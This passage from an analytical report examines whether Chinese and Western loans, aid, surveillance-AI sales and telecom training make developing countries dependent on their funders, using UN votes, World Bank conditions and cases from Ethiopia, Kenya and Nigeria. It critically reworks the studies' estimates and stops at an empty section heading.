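In Steinwand's preferred model, extra arrears move a country's position towards the United States by

(0.036 + 3.801 × tilt) × extra arrears

The model also controls for the previous year's position, total debt, the share of debt in dollars, income, population, lasting differences between countries, and events that affected all countries in a given year.

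In his typical case, tilt is 0.11, the median among country-years in which China holds more than half the debt. Solving the tilt formula for s shows that China holds about 73 per cent. If arrears rise by 69.3 million dollars, or 0.693 units, the shift is

(0.036 + 3.801 × 0.11) × 0.693 ≈ 0.31

China and the United States were 4.36 apart in 2020, so the country moves about 7 per cent of the way from China's position to the American one.

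The paper's text wrongly says that each extra million dollars of arrears moves a country that owes everything to China by 0.38. The correct figure is 0.038, as in Steinwand's own appendix, because 3.801 is the effect of 100 million dollars. With the wrong figure, about 11.5 million dollars of missed payments would move such a country all the way from China's position to the American one. With the correct figure it would take about 115 million, which is still hard to believe. The typical case is unaffected, but the estimate is probably unreliable for countries that owe nearly everything to China.

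In the model, a country keeps about 68 per cent of its position from one year to the next, so a shift fades gradually. If the arrears disappeared after a year, a shift of 0.31 would shrink to about 0.2 the next year and 0.1 two years after that. If the arrears remained, the shifts would add up to about 1.0 in the long run, or 23 per cent of the distance between China and the United States.

Steinwand argues that governments in default need Western help because China rarely writes off debts. If he is right, roads and phone networks that China has already paid for do little to keep a government voting with China, and its votes depend on who can provide money next. This fits the theory of aid as payment for policy. It doesn't count against the theory of switching costs, because a government can change its UN votes without replacing any equipment. Default also doesn't free a government from outside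 influence, since it now has to please a different funder.

The study is a weak basis for precise conclusions because few of its observations involve heavy debts to China. Its 672 country-years have an average tilt of only 0.041, equivalent in total to about 28 country-years in which China held all the debt. The key estimate also depends on country-years with both tilt and arrears, so a few countries in a few bad years could determine the result.

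Steinwand's other results are mixed:

- On simple averages, countries with heavier debts to China were closer to the Western position than the others, whether or not they had large arrears. He points out that these averages include the 1990s, when China lent little. In the full model, tilt on its own moves countries towards China, but the effect is not statistically significant. His starting assumption, that debt to China brings votes for China, therefore has less support than his finding about default.
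- When he replaces tilt with China's plain share of the debt, the effect of arrears is significant only at the 10 per cent level, a looser standard than the usual 5 per cent.
- He also uses an instrument that combines the strength of the dollar and American interest rates with each country's share of debt in dollars. The estimate rises from 3.8 to 13.5, again significant only at the 10 per cent level. Steinwand takes the larger figure as a sign that his main estimate is cautious, but an imprecise instrument can also produce a large number by chance.
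- In the typical case, an influence that he had not measured would have to explain about 10 per cent of the remaining variation in both arrears and votes to remove the effect. It would need to explain only about 3 per cent to make the effect statistically insignificant.

The direction of the finding is plausible, and the instrument gives the same direction, but the size could easily be wrong.

### Why a UN vote is a weak stand-in for an AI law

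General Assembly resolutions are mostly recommendations. A foreign ministry can change its vote on a distant conflict in an afternoon, and few people at home will notice. A law on AI binds companies, hospitals and the police. A parliament has to pass it, a regulator needs staff and a budget to enforce it, and local firms will lobby over it. If finance does move UN votes, that shows funders can influence a decision that is easy to change, but not that the same money could secure a law.

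The scores also contain almost nothing about technology. In a year with 78 votes, a government that switched from opposing China to agreeing with it on a single AI resolution would raise its score by

1 ÷ 78 ≈ 0.013

and a researcher could not tell this from a changed vote on nuclear weapons. A government could therefore reverse its whole position on AI while its score hardly moved. It could also vote with China on human rights every year and still copy its AI law from the European Union.

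Steady votes also wouldn't prove that a provider had no influence, since a provider that helps draft a country's first AI rules can shape its policy without changing how it votes. To detect that kind of policy dependence, researchers would need to compare the country's AI rules with the provider's templates and with any drafts the government wrote before it received help.

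## Whether finance changes domestic rules and institutions

Economic policy is a better place to look for a funder's influence on domestic rules than votes in the General Assembly. The World Bank lists the reforms it wants in return for a loan, so researchers can count them and check whether governments carry them out. If Chinese money lets a government refuse some of these reforms, it has affected the country's rules even if Beijing asked for nothing.

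### Fewer conditions from the World Bank

The average World Bank loan to an African country had 6.5 conditions in 1980, 36.5 in 1988 and 7.6 in 2013. Hernandez (2015), in *Are “New” Donors Challenging World Bank Conditionality?*, suspected that competition explained part of the fall, because a government with another offer can turn down a demanding lender. Angola did so after its civil war ended in 2002. The World Bank and the IMF planned to help pay for rebuilding if the government opened its markets, became more transparent and stopped using oil as collateral for short-term loans. Angola instead accepted China's offer of a $2 billion loan secured on oil.

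To see whether this was a general pattern, Hernandez compared the number of conditions in each African country's World Bank loans with the aid it had received from China and other funders the year before. He estimates that countries got 16 per cent fewer conditions for each log point of extra Chinese aid, which means aid about 2.7 times as large. The journal version, Hernandez (2017), gives 15 per cent for every "percentage-point" increase in aid, which would be a far stronger effect and is probably a wording error.

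Even the 16 per cent looks too high. The results table reports changes in the number of conditions, and its entry for Chinese aid is −0.153. Hernandez turned this into a percentage with a formula meant for estimates on a logarithmic scale. The same column has an entry of −15.87 for income per person. As a number of conditions, this means that a country 2.7 times as rich gets about 16 fewer, which is believable. On a logarithmic scale, it would mean that such a country gets almost none. So 2.7 times as much Chinese aid goes with about 0.15 fewer conditions, and on a loan with 15 conditions that is

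0.153 ÷ 15 ≈ 0.01

or 1 per cent. The effect is larger for a country that had no Chinese aid before. Low-income African countries received an average of 47 million dollars a year from China. If the model counts aid in single dollars, going from nothing to 47 million is a rise of 17.7 log points, which would remove about 2.7 conditions, or 18 per cent of the same loan. What seems to matter is having a Chinese funder at all, much more than how generous that funder is.

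The result is also fragile. It loses statistical significance when Hernandez keeps only the significant control variables, and regains it when he adds aid from Arab donors. It appears only in low-income countries, although he had expected richer borrowers to win bigger concessions. His count also gives the sale of a state railway the same weight as a minor administrative change. Maroof, in *Assessing the Impact of China's Aid on the World Bank Conditionality*, partly addressed this problem by separating *prior actions*, the legal conditions that determine whether the Bank pays, from *benchmarks*, which only describe a project's contents and progress. Maroof also concluded that China is challenging the way the Bank gives aid in Africa. But other research, summarised in *Chinese aid and democratic values in Latin America* (Freytag, Kautz and Wolf, 2024), found no change in the lending patterns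 of the World Bank or the regional banks.

### Compliance and reform under Chinese finance

A government with a second funder can also accept the World Bank's conditions and then ignore them. Freytag and colleagues report that Watkins (2022) found that countries receiving Chinese money comply less with the conditions of international organisations.

In an AidData working paper, Brazys and Vadlamannati studied economic policy more broadly in 117 countries from 2000 to 2014. They used an index of economic freedom that runs from 0 to 10 and rises when a government frees trade, protects property or loosens business regulation. They used two instrumental variables: the steel measure from the research on aid and growth, and visits by the Dalai Lama, which tend to displease the Chinese government.

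More Chinese money per person slowed reform, with an estimated effect of −0.0508 per log point. A country that received 250 dollars per person would therefore fall behind one that received 1.45 dollars by

0.0508 × ln(250 ÷ 1.45) ≈ 0.26

points in a year, when the average country gained 0.03. The gap would not widen forever, because the model also pulls each country back towards its usual level by about 41 per cent of the difference each year. If the money kept coming, the gap would settle at about 0.26 ÷ 0.407, or 0.64 points. But without the instruments the estimate is only −0.0032, about a sixteenth as large. The direction is the same both ways, and the size depends almost entirely on the instruments.

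The effect on reform came from aid, and commercial loans had no measurable effect. Brazys and Vadlamannati explain this by how freely leaders can use the money. A leader can spend a cash grant on public jobs or subsidies to keep supporters happy and put off an unpopular reform, whereas a loan for a mine has to be spent on the mine. If so, training courses should also have little effect on reform, as the theory of aid as payment for policy implies.

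Their example is Micronesia, a Pacific state where foreign aid routinely exceeded 80 per cent of the government's budget. In 2004, at the urging of major donors, it began to replace local sales taxes with a national value added tax. By 2013 the national legislature and two of the four states had passed the necessary laws, but the other two had not, and the reform stalled. An American-majority committee had to approve how Micronesia spent its American grants, whereas Chinese grants came without conditions. Brazys, who had worked for the Micronesian government, heard senior officials, including the president, describe China as an alternative to American support.

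The dates weaken the case. Before the reform failed, the study records a Chinese promise of 4 million dollars in 2008 and a payment of 1.5 million in 2011. The larger promise of 10 million, about 4 per cent of the economy, came in 2015. Wholesalers and retailers opposed the new tax from the start, and their opposition alone might have stopped it.

Neither the index nor the Micronesian case shows a government copying Chinese rules. A lower score can mean that a government has abandoned a reform or that it has deliberately regulated more. A government that drops a reform because China is paying is, strictly speaking, policy dependent, but it is doing what its leaders wanted all along, and China gains no particular policy from it. A second funder can free a government from one set of rules without imposing another. The citizens who would have benefited from the reform lose out.

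This freedom may not last. *The Political Economy of Chinese Debt and IMF Conditionality* notes that countries that borrow from China eventually return to the IMF and its conditions. Hameiri and Jones (2025), in *International Development Financing in the Second Cold War*, argue that China and the Western donors are both cutting back, and that their terms are converging on a less generous middle ground. That would make it harder for governments to play one lender against the other.

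### Support for democracy in Latin America

Chinese money might also weaken democratic institutions by changing what citizens want, either because China's success makes its political system look attractive or because its loans replace Western aid that promotes democracy. Freytag and colleagues tested this with surveys of about 177,000 people in 18 Latin American countries between 2003 and 2013. About 96 per cent of the money they call "aid" was on commercial or unclear terms, and six of the 18 countries received no new Chinese commitments between 2002 and 2013.

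Respondents could say that democracy is preferable to any other kind of government, that an authoritarian government can sometimes be better, or that the kind of government makes no difference to them. With the steel instrument and a full set of controls, one log point more Chinese money per person raised the share choosing democracy by about 5 percentage points. The share choosing authoritarian government did not change measurably.

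A second question asked whether democracy, despite its problems, is still the best form of government. The estimated effect was a fall of 2.7 points, which is not statistically significant, and the data are consistent with anything from a fall of about 7 points to a small rise. The authors conclude that Chinese money did not reduce support for democracy, which is sensible given that answers to the two questions moved in different directions. They suggest that the projects may have improved the economy and made people more content with their system of government.

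A survey of citizens is weak evidence about laws, since a government can restrict the press while most voters still prefer democracy. The same paper reviews research on governments, which is less reassuring but inconsistent. Li (2017) found that countries receiving large shares of Chinese aid were less likely to become democracies. Bader (2015) found that Chinese aid did not generally help autocrats survive, though autocrats lasted longer where their country depended on exports to China. That exception is close to what Hirschman would have expected, because it comes from trade.

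### Who buys surveillance AI

Facial recognition is the only kind of AI for which researchers have compared a large number of sales with what happened to the buyers' political institutions. Beraja, Kao and colleagues, in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, built the list of deals in three stages:

1. They checked the 1,300 sources behind a 2019 report by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, and found 313 real deals.
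2. They searched the websites and news coverage of every firm in the report, which brought the total to 1,377.
3. To catch firms that the report had missed, they repeated the search for 2,878 surveillance AI companies in a financial database, and reached the total of 1,636 given earlier.

Software picked out the buyer, seller and year, and a person checked each entry. In the April 2025 version of the paper, China made 250 of the deals and the United States 215. The statistical tests use only the 100 largest economies, which leaves 1,488 deals and is why the Chinese and American counts given earlier are slightly lower. The list depends on public announcements, so it misses secret sales. It also includes sales to private companies and some uses that have little to do with watching citizens, such as security on a bridge.

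The researchers divide the buyers by a standard democracy score. The table gives the average number of deals per country between 2008 and 2021.

| Seller | 48 strong democracies | 52 weak democracies and autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| All countries | 18.2 | 8.5 |

Strong democracies bought more than twice as much, largely because they are richer. To allow for this, Beraja and colleagues compared trade in surveillance AI with trade in other advanced technologies, such as robots. On that comparison, China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to a weak democracy or autocracy than to a strong democracy. American sales showed no such bias. The first restrictions on such sales by IBM, Microsoft and Google came in 2018, but the results for China look similar for earlier years.

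Political unrest seems to be one reason governments buy Chinese surveillance AI. In weak democracies and autocracies, one standard deviation more unrest than usual in a year raised the chance of a deal by 7 to 10 percentage points. Purchases did not rise in the years before the unrest, so the increase does not appear to continue an earlier trend. Unrest did not lead to more purchases of American surveillance AI or other advanced Chinese technology, and strong democracies did not buy more Chinese surveillance AI when unrest rose. Arms imports from China also rose with unrest, but Chinese investment in infrastructure did not. This suggests that governments wanted tools of control when they felt threatened.

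The evidence for this timing is only moderately strong. The estimates are close to the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance. The measure of unrest counts events in news reports, including sanctions and official investigations as well as protests. Because the data are yearly, they cannot show whether a sale came before or after protests in the same year.

Beraja and colleagues also asked whether Chinese finance leads to purchases, since a government might prefer cameras that fit the infrastructure China has paid for. They found no sign of this. One standard deviation more finance changed the chance of a Chinese deal by 0.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 4.9, so the true effect could be anywhere from a fall of 9 points to a rise of 10. This counts slightly against Thibaut's idea that each layer of Chinese technology sells the next. But the measure covers all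 finance, including for roads and dams, and a proper test would compare countries that have Chinese phone networks with similar countries that do not.

### Whether the technology changed the governments that bought it

Institutions got worse in many of the countries that bought Chinese surveillance AI. The study measures institutions with an index of how fair, peaceful and open to observers a country's elections are, and compares the years around 2006 with those around 2020. Among 46 weak democracies and autocracies, buying one standard deviation more Chinese surveillance AI in years of high unrest was associated with a fall of about 0.56 in the index, nearly as large as the typical difference between two such countries. The fall is 0.53 after controlling for total purchases, total unrest, trade and income.

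This has two possible explanations. The demand explanation is that the government has already decided to tighten control, and it buys cameras, harasses the opposition and stops inviting election observers as parts of one plan. The supply explanation is that the technology changes the government, which would have stayed more open if nobody had sold it the cameras.

The design supports the demand explanation much better. The researchers show that purchases rise with unrest, but they have no instrumental variable for the purchases, and they describe the purchases and the decline as possible "joint outcomes" of a move towards political control. The comparison with American sales also supports the demand explanation. Weak democracies and autocracies that bought American surveillance AI in years of unrest saw their index fall by 0.54 to 0.68, about as much as with Chinese purchases, although these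 estimates are less precise. If Chinese technology itself spread Chinese politics, American purchases should have been accompanied by a smaller decline.

The American comparison does not rule out that surveillance technology damages institutions regardless of who makes it, or that better tools give more control to governments already seeking it. Of the 21 countries that bought more than the median amount of Chinese surveillance AI in years of unrest, one became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that bought less. The difference hints at such effects, but six transitions are too few to prove much. If purchases made no difference and the transitions fell at random among the 44 countries, the heavier buyers would have had at most one about 11 per cent of the time.

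To test the supply explanation convincingly, a study would need an event, such as a price cut, that reached only some countries for reasons unrelated to their politics. It would then have to show that elections in those countries got worse afterwards.

The study also provides little evidence about whether buyers became dependent on a supplier, because it records who bought but not whether they later tried to switch suppliers or changed policy to please the seller.

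### Whether Western rules outlast the payments

Conditions on Western finance raise the same problem of separating the lender's influence from what the government already wanted. A government that passes a law at the World Bank's request may have wanted the law anyway and welcomed the chance to blame the Bank for it.

*The Evolution of Aid Conditionality* (Guillaumont, Boussichas and Dsouza, 2023), a review of 20 years of research, concludes that economic conditions on aid have mostly failed to get governments to adopt structural reforms. The results for political conditions, such as respect for human rights, are ambiguous, partly because it is hard to measure what counts as a condition. The review adds that donors apply political conditions less consistently when they have a geopolitical interest in the recipient, which makes the threat to stop paying less believable.

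Two older studies that Hernandez cites help to explain this failure. Svensson (2003) examined around 200 World Bank reform programmes and found that payments did not depend on whether governments had made the reforms. Kilby (2009) found that the Bank paid less to governments that broke their promises, unless they were political allies of the United States. A borrower that expects the money anyway has little reason to pass an unpopular law. In one exception, Brazys and Vadlamannati found that countries that received more aid from the European Union (EU) reformed faster, while American aid made no difference. They attributed this to the EU's more active use of policy conditions. Their result covers the period when the money was arriving, so it cannot show whether the reforms lasted after the aid stopped.

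Critics of conditionality believe that the reforms do last. Eurodad, a European network that campaigns on debt, claims in *Flawed conditions* that loan conditions tend to "lock in" an agenda set by donors. It based this claim on the conditions in 53 World Bank operations from 2017. These show what the Bank asked for, but to find out whether governments were locked in, Eurodad would have had to check years later which reforms were still in force.

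There seems to be no systematic study of whether countries reverse reforms tied to World Bank, IMF or EU finance. Reversals do happen, as when Chad changed its oil revenue law while the World Bank could still freeze payments. After the last payment, a lender can do little more than refuse the next loan.

Some reforms should be easier to reverse than others. A government that has sold its phone company would have to buy it back or seize it, and the new owners would resist. A limit on public spending lasts only as long as each year's budget respects it. A rule requiring safety tests for AI, of the kind some governments are now writing, would be closer to the spending limit, because enforcing it costs money every year.

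Researchers could settle the question with records that mostly exist already. They could compare 100 laws that governments passed to meet a lender's conditions with 100 similar laws that the same governments passed without any. If 40 of the first group and 25 of the second were repealed within ten years (invented figures), conditions would have produced less durable laws. If many of the 40 repeals came soon after the final payment, it would be fairly clear that governments had kept those laws to get the money. The researchers would also have to check enforcement, because a government can keep a law on the books and stop applying it. Guillaumont and colleagues mention the fear that conditionality becomes "a game of pretend", which a count of repeals alone would not detect.

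## What happened after telecom loans and technical training

A phone network needs new equipment every few years, so later contracts show whether a government stayed with the supplier that came with the first loan. Because staying is weak evidence of dependency on its own, the most useful cases are those in which a government had a dispute with its supplier and asked competitors for prices, as Ethiopia did.

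### Ethiopia's first supplier and its rivals

In 2006 Ethiopia's state telephone monopoly signed a $1.5 billion contract with ZTE, which also provided the credit. A World Bank study of corruption in the country, reported by HumanIPO, criticised the monopoly for holding no official tender and for not telling potential suppliers what financing it wanted. That November, according to AidData's *ZTE donates equipment worth $10 million USD*, ZTE gave the country's telecoms training centre $10 million worth of equipment so new engineers could learn on ZTE's machines.

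ZTE nevertheless lost its position as main supplier. In 2013 the monopoly, now called Ethio Telecom, divided a $1.6 billion upgrade equally between Huawei and ZTE, as ITWeb's *China's ZTE clinches $800mn Ethiopia mobile network deal* (2013) reported. Each firm took responsibility for a group of zones. Both firms lent Ethio Telecom the money and seem to have got it from the same Chinese policy bank, so Ethiopia probably had only one real lender despite having two competing suppliers.

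The Huawei half went ahead without any known dispute, but the ZTE half led to one. AidData's *ZTE provides $300 million, China Eximbank-backed supplier's credit for Ethio Telecom* gives the fullest account of the dispute. ZTE refused to replace an old network in the capital, Addis Ababa, unless it received another $150 million. In April 2014 Ethio Telecom's board chair, a government minister, cancelled the agreement. Ethio Telecom then asked Nokia and Ericsson to take three zones each. Nokia did not reply, and Ericsson offered to build four.

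When ZTE learned of the talks with Ericsson, it agreed to replace the old network at no extra charge, but it was too late to win back all six zones. ZTE signed for the remaining two in December 2014, a few hours before Ethio Telecom and Ericsson completed their deal. Lock-in theory predicts that a supplier will demand more money after signing, as ZTE did, but ZTE dropped the demand once a rival was ready to do the work.

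### What it cost to replace ZTE

Ericsson's deal differed from ZTE's mainly in the credit, and its work was not obviously more expensive. Its $550 million for four zones comes to about $138 million each, compared with $133 million each in ZTE's original deal, although the zones differ in size.

| | ZTE's original credit | Ericsson's first offer |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | $800 million for six zones | $550 million for four zones |
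| Maturity | 13 years, with a 3-year grace period | 10 years |
| Interest | Variable, about 1.99% at signing | 7.5% |

Suppose that Ethio Telecom repays $550 million in ten equal yearly instalments, starting in the first year on Ericsson's terms and in the fourth year on ZTE's. If neither rate changes, adding up the balance owed in each year gives 3,025 million for Ericsson and 4,675 million for ZTE, so the interest is

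Ericsson: 0.075 × 3,025 ≈ $227 million
ZTE: 0.0199 × 4,675 ≈ $93 million

and Ericsson's credit costs $134 million more. ZTE's new credit may have added to this. AidData now puts it at $300 million, which brings the total borrowing to $850 million, or $50 million more than the original plan. An older record, AidData's *[Cancelled Portion] China Eximbank provides $800 million export seller's credit to ZTE*, assumed $250 million, which would mean no increase. Replacing ZTE in four zones therefore cost somewhere between $134 million and about $190 million. Paying ZTE's extra $150 million, with interest on the old terms, would have cost about $175 million.

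This comparison is only rough because Ericsson's final terms differed from its first offer, and AidData reports only that Ericsson's interest rate stayed above ZTE's. ZTE's cheap credit also became expensive because its rate moved with the market, and by September 2024 it was 7.26 per cent, according to the Ethiopian government's debt records. However, ZTE later gave Ethio Telecom about three more years to repay.

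Even so, the case suggests that leaving a supplier can cost about as much as accepting its terms, and that most of the cost of leaving can come from losing the supplier's cheap credit. The technical cost was probably low because Ethiopia was about to replace old equipment anyway. A government that left halfway through the life of a new network would have to abandon equipment that still worked.

By 2026 each firm was winning new work in its own territory. In March Ericsson signed a contract to upgrade 1,500 sites in the zone it manages, according to ENA's *Ethio Telecom, Ericsson Sign Network Expansion, Modernization Agreement* (2026). Four days later the same state news agency announced ZTE's contract for 647 sites in its zone, in *Ethio telecom, ZTE Seal Major Network Expansion Deal* (2026). Switching costs would produce this pattern, which holds for the Swedish firm as much as for the Chinese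 one. Ericsson (2026) presents its contract as part of a 132-year partnership with the country. But nobody has published rival bids for these zones, so each firm may also have won because it was the cheapest at upgrading its own equipment.

Developing Telecoms' *Ethio Telecom lines up vendor deals at MWC26 for network modernisation* (2026) also reports that deals with Huawei and Nokia were forthcoming. If Nokia wins sites in another firm's zone, that would be good evidence that Ethio Telecom can still change suppliers.

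### A rival operator with other funders

Ethiopia also ended Ethio Telecom's monopoly. In May 2021 it sold a licence for $850 million to a consortium led by Safaricom, Kenya's largest mobile operator, that also included Vodafone, Vodacom, a British state investor and Japan's Sumitomo. TeleGeography's *All Change in Ethiopia* reports that the government rejected a $600 million bid from the South African operator MTN as too low.

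The new company's funders were mostly Western governments and the World Bank Group. Techweez (2020) reported an agreement for a $500 million loan from the American agency DFC. IFC, the World Bank Group's private-sector arm, later announced an equity investment of $157.4 million and a $100 million loan, alongside $1 billion in guarantees from the group's insurance agency, MIGA. IFC does not name DFC among the partners, so DFC may not have paid out its loan.

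MIGA's *Safaricom Telecommunications Ethiopia* dates the start of commercial service to 6 October 2022 and estimates that the network will cost $8 billion over ten years. The company had hoped to start in April but was delayed, partly because roaming negotiations with Ethio Telecom were slow. A new operator may depend on the incumbent even when it owes nothing to the incumbent's suppliers.

Ethiopians can now choose between two operators in the cities the newer one covers, but Ethio Telecom still has to maintain the same equipment. It awarded its 2026 contracts to its existing suppliers, as theory suggests it would if the second funder does not help pay for switching.

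Operators with Western funding do not always buy Western equipment. *How Huawei Succeeds in Africa* (Tugendhat, 2020) reports that Huawei is the biggest supplier to Safaricom in Kenya, and that Vodafone and Vodacom are committed Huawei customers. A lender can require other suppliers, as DFC reportedly did in Ecuador, but otherwise the operator chooses its equipment.

### Repeat contracts and fast finance in Kenya

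Huawei opened a Nairobi office in 1998 with fewer than ten employees. From 1999 it worked with Telkom Kenya, the state operator, on a 450-million-shilling platform for prepaid calling cards and toll-free numbers. In 2004 it won a $34 million contract to upgrade the same platform. *Digital Infrastructure, China, and the Reorganization of Dependency*, a draft book chapter based partly on Kenyan newspaper archives, describes both deals.

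More than 20 firms bid for the upgrade, and Huawei won by charging less than its rivals. An incumbent exploiting a captive customer would have charged more, so the low price is evidence against lock-in, even though Huawei was the first supplier and its new equipment had to work with the old. Western competitors complained that the price was unsustainable, because Huawei had cut it by about 65 per cent to $4.8 million. That figure does not fit a $34 million contract, so it probably refers to one part of the work. Huawei may still have accepted a low margin in the hope of earning more from later contracts, as switching-cost theory would predict. Testing that would require the prices Telkom Kenya paid afterwards.

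The chapter calls the result "operational dependency", meaning that a state can use a system to govern without fully controlling it. The term reasonably describes any government that relies on outside engineers, but it doesn't measure how much the government would have to pay to hire different ones.

Georgetown Security Studies Review's *No One Waits for Washington* argues that Kenya kept choosing Huawei mainly because the Chinese offer was faster. Huawei worked on the national fibre network from the mid-2000s and later supplied the government's cloud, national data centre systems and parts of Konza Technopolis, a planned technology city. American officials urged Kenya to reconsider Huawei when the country was planning its 5G network, but ministries still hired the company for these projects. China Exim could cover everything from the loan to installation in one agreement, whereas DFC and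 the Millennium Challenge Corporation, an American agency that funds development projects, required feasibility studies, compliance checks and competitive bidding before construction. A minister facing an election therefore had good reason to prefer the Chinese package.

The argument is plausible, but the article does not compare the delivery times of any projects. The single package shortens the time before construction begins, but it may not shorten construction. Huawei signed the loan for its part of the Ethiopian upgrade in January 2013, and that part was not ready until 2017. An American loan to a private operator can also be arranged before the operator has a licence, as Safaricom's was in Ethiopia.

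If governments pick Huawei for speed, they choose freely each time, and a faster American lender could win them over. But the article also mentions that years of working with Huawei had made its systems familiar to Kenyan engineers and reduced the need for retraining. That familiarity creates a switching cost that grows with each contract, and governments with high switching costs would stay with Huawei even if an American lender matched China Exim's speed.

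Purchases by Kenya's private operators suggest that the country as a whole is not captive to Chinese suppliers. In 2018 Airtel, which had 23 per cent of the market, bought from Ericsson and Nokia and used no Chinese network equipment. Safaricom bought from Ericsson and Nokia as well as Huawei.

Finance alone does not seem to keep customers either. According to Tugendhat, China Exim had lent about $3.9 billion for ZTE's projects in Africa since 2000 and about $2.9 billion for Huawei's since 2004. Yet ZTE was barely visible in Kenya, and its office in Lagos, Nigeria, had about a dozen staff when Huawei's had nearly 300.

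### Reliance on Chinese firms across Africa

*Africa's roads to digital development* (Arnold, 2024) compares 42 countries in sub-Saharan Africa to find out how widely they rely on Chinese firms. At least 38 had worked closely with Chinese companies on fibre networks, data centres or technical skills, according to Arnold's summary in The Conversation. Between 2010 and 2023, when these firms were most active, the share of the region's people living within reach of at least a 3G signal rose from 22 to 83 per cent.

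Arnold's concern is what she calls *structural power*, a term from the British scholar Susan Strange. A country has ordinary power over another if it can make that country do something it would not otherwise do. It has structural power if it shapes the conditions under which other countries make their choices, so that it may never need to ask for anything. Arnold looks for this power in three places:

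- Fibre networks give Chinese firms control over production, because they make the equipment that other digital services need.
- Data centres may affect security, because the firms that build them could gain access to what they hold.
- Research partnerships spread Chinese norms and technical standards, which then influence what local engineers design.

Arnold argues that Chinese finance makes all three possible. She tested this with *qualitative comparative analysis*, in which a researcher records whether each country has certain features, such as a lot of Chinese aid, and looks for the combinations that go together with close ties to Chinese firms. She found that Chinese aid was the main driver of these ties and that loans mattered less.

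The method works less well when nearly every country has the same outcome. If all 38 countries are among the 42 she compared, only four are left to show what happens without close ties. It is also hard to tell from such a comparison whether aid brought in the Chinese firms or followed them. The finding that aid matters more than loans is still interesting because free AI training resembles aid.

Claims of structural power are also hard to disprove. Arnold writes that cooperation "could" give China "latent control", but a government under latent control behaves just like a free one until that control is used. More practically, she warns against relying too heavily on one supplier, and recommends buying from several and pressing for interoperability (equipment from different makers working together). In Ethiopia, the harder problem was finding a second supplier that could offer credit on similar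 terms.

China Exim financed Tanzania's national fibre backbone, and Chinese companies built it. Loans of this kind normally come with a Chinese contractor, so counting Chinese-built projects like this one gives little evidence of whether Tanzania was locked in. A better test would be who wins later contracts that Tanzania pays for from its own budget and that any company can bid on.

In her thesis, *The international politics of digital development* (2024), Arnold found that African countries were more likely than other developing countries to adopt digital policies, which she attributes to their historical and present ties with Europe. If she is right, the country that supplies the cables may not be the one that influences the rules.

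### What Huawei's trainees learned

Training can tie engineers to one company's products or teach them skills they can use elsewhere. Tugendhat investigated this in Kenya and Nigeria in 2018 through about 40 interviews with suppliers, phone operators, universities and officials. Huawei set up eight training centres in Africa between 2004 and 2017. The one in Nairobi had four lecturers, all Kenyan, and trained about 1,000 people in 2017, by Huawei's estimate.

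The Huawei training served three groups. Operators' staff learned the basics of the equipment their employers had bought, usually in one to three weeks. Local subcontractors learned to install it and find faults. Independent technicians who sell and install equipment for manufacturers learned Huawei's alternatives to products they already knew. None of them learned to design equipment, and Huawei, like Ericsson and Nokia, did its research elsewhere.

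These skills seem to have carried over well to other firms' equipment. Most of the local engineers Tugendhat interviewed had moved between the four big suppliers, Cisco, Ericsson, Huawei and Nokia. One had left Nokia for Huawei, then returned to Nokia in a better job. A Nigerian operator that had been paying Huawei's engineers to fix serious faults decided to hire former Huawei employees instead. In Kenya, 65 employees left Huawei in 2016, and 30 of them went to work for the government.

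Basic retraining is also cheap. A lecturer at an independent Kenyan institute put the usual price at about $1,200 per person per week. In 2018 Telkom Kenya asked for bids to train eight to ten engineers on 4G equipment from several makers. Three weeks for ten engineers would cost

10 × 3 × $1,200 = $36,000

which is about 0.1 per cent of what Telkom Kenya agreed to pay for its 2004 upgrade. Short courses are therefore a small part of the cost of changing supplier. Experience takes much longer to replace, since Huawei's and Nokia's engineers described 70 per cent of their own training as learning on the job.

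After follow-up interviews that continued until 2021, Tugendhat was less optimistic, concluding that Huawei's investments had transferred no significant knowledge that could help either country upgrade its industry. He blamed obstacles within the two countries as well as the limits that Huawei, like other suppliers, places on what it shares. The two findings are compatible, because an engineer who can maintain both Huawei and Ericsson networks makes it easier for the country to change foreign suppliers but does not enable it to manage without one. The same could easily be true of AI courses that teach people to use models but not to build them.

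Other evidence on the courses is thin. Huawei helped distribute a survey that drew 51 responses, and 30 per cent of the respondents said they had used their new skills in a project. Satisfied trainees were probably more likely to reply. Some of the planned training ended early or never began. A Huawei laboratory at a Nairobi university closed after little more than a year, and a $6 million innovation centre announced for Lagos was never built.

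### Who maintains the network

Maintenance contracts probably create more dependence than training does. Since profits fell around 2008, operators in both countries have increasingly paid equipment makers to run their networks under contracts of two or three years. In Nigeria, Huawei ran the networks of both Airtel and MTN, including equipment made by its rivals. Operators then trained fewer of their own staff. The company that maintains a network also advises the operator on replacing equipment, and Tugendhat found that it usually proposed swapping competitors' equipment for its own. An equipment maker can therefore win the next sale without offering a loan or a long contract.

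But Ericsson won Nigeria's first contract of this kind in 2008, and Huawei later took over the market. MTN had traditionally been a big Ericsson customer across Africa. By 2018 one of its managers estimated that Huawei equipment carried 55 per cent of MTN Nigeria's revenue, ZTE's 25 per cent and Ericsson's 20 per cent. MTN Nigeria's shift from an established Western supplier to mostly Chinese ones suggests that its switching costs were manageable when the new suppliers offered good terms.

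Huawei may be vulnerable too, because the subcontractors it trains can offer their services directly to operators. American Tower Corporation started in Nigeria as Huawei's subcontractor and then took over Airtel's towers and their power supply. Huawei kept the more technical work of monitoring the equipment and fixing faults. Safaricom also occasionally tried to hire Huawei's subcontractors directly, but became more cautious after a fatal accident in 2017.

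### Dependence on Cisco

The clearest case of reliance on a Western supplier in Tugendhat's study is Cisco, the American maker of network equipment for businesses and governments. Most Kenyan and Nigerian employers preferred Cisco certificates to any others, and every university he visited that prepared students for telecoms jobs offered some Cisco qualification. Students or their universities paid for the courses, so Cisco earned money from training the people who would later recommend and install its products. In Telkom Kenya's 2004 tender, Alcatel and many of the other bidders planned to use Cisco equipment, which left them little room to undercut one another.

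This dependence came from many individual decisions, and no government lent money to create it. Students chose the certificates that employers wanted, and employers chose the equipment that technicians knew. A country could become dependent in the same way on an AI company whose tools most of its programmers had learned.

Huawei sought out technicians with Cisco qualifications and lowered their cost of switching by subsidising retraining and giving them large discounts on its exams. Interviewees said the retraining was easy because the two firms' products were so similar. Huawei also sent its own engineers to help the technicians win contracts, which Cisco did not do. Cisco was still ahead in 2018, but one interviewee ranked Huawei second in the local market for routers and switches and said it was catching up fast. A government worried about depending on one supplier could likewise pay to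 train its engineers on a second supplier's products.

### A statistical test in Southeast Asia

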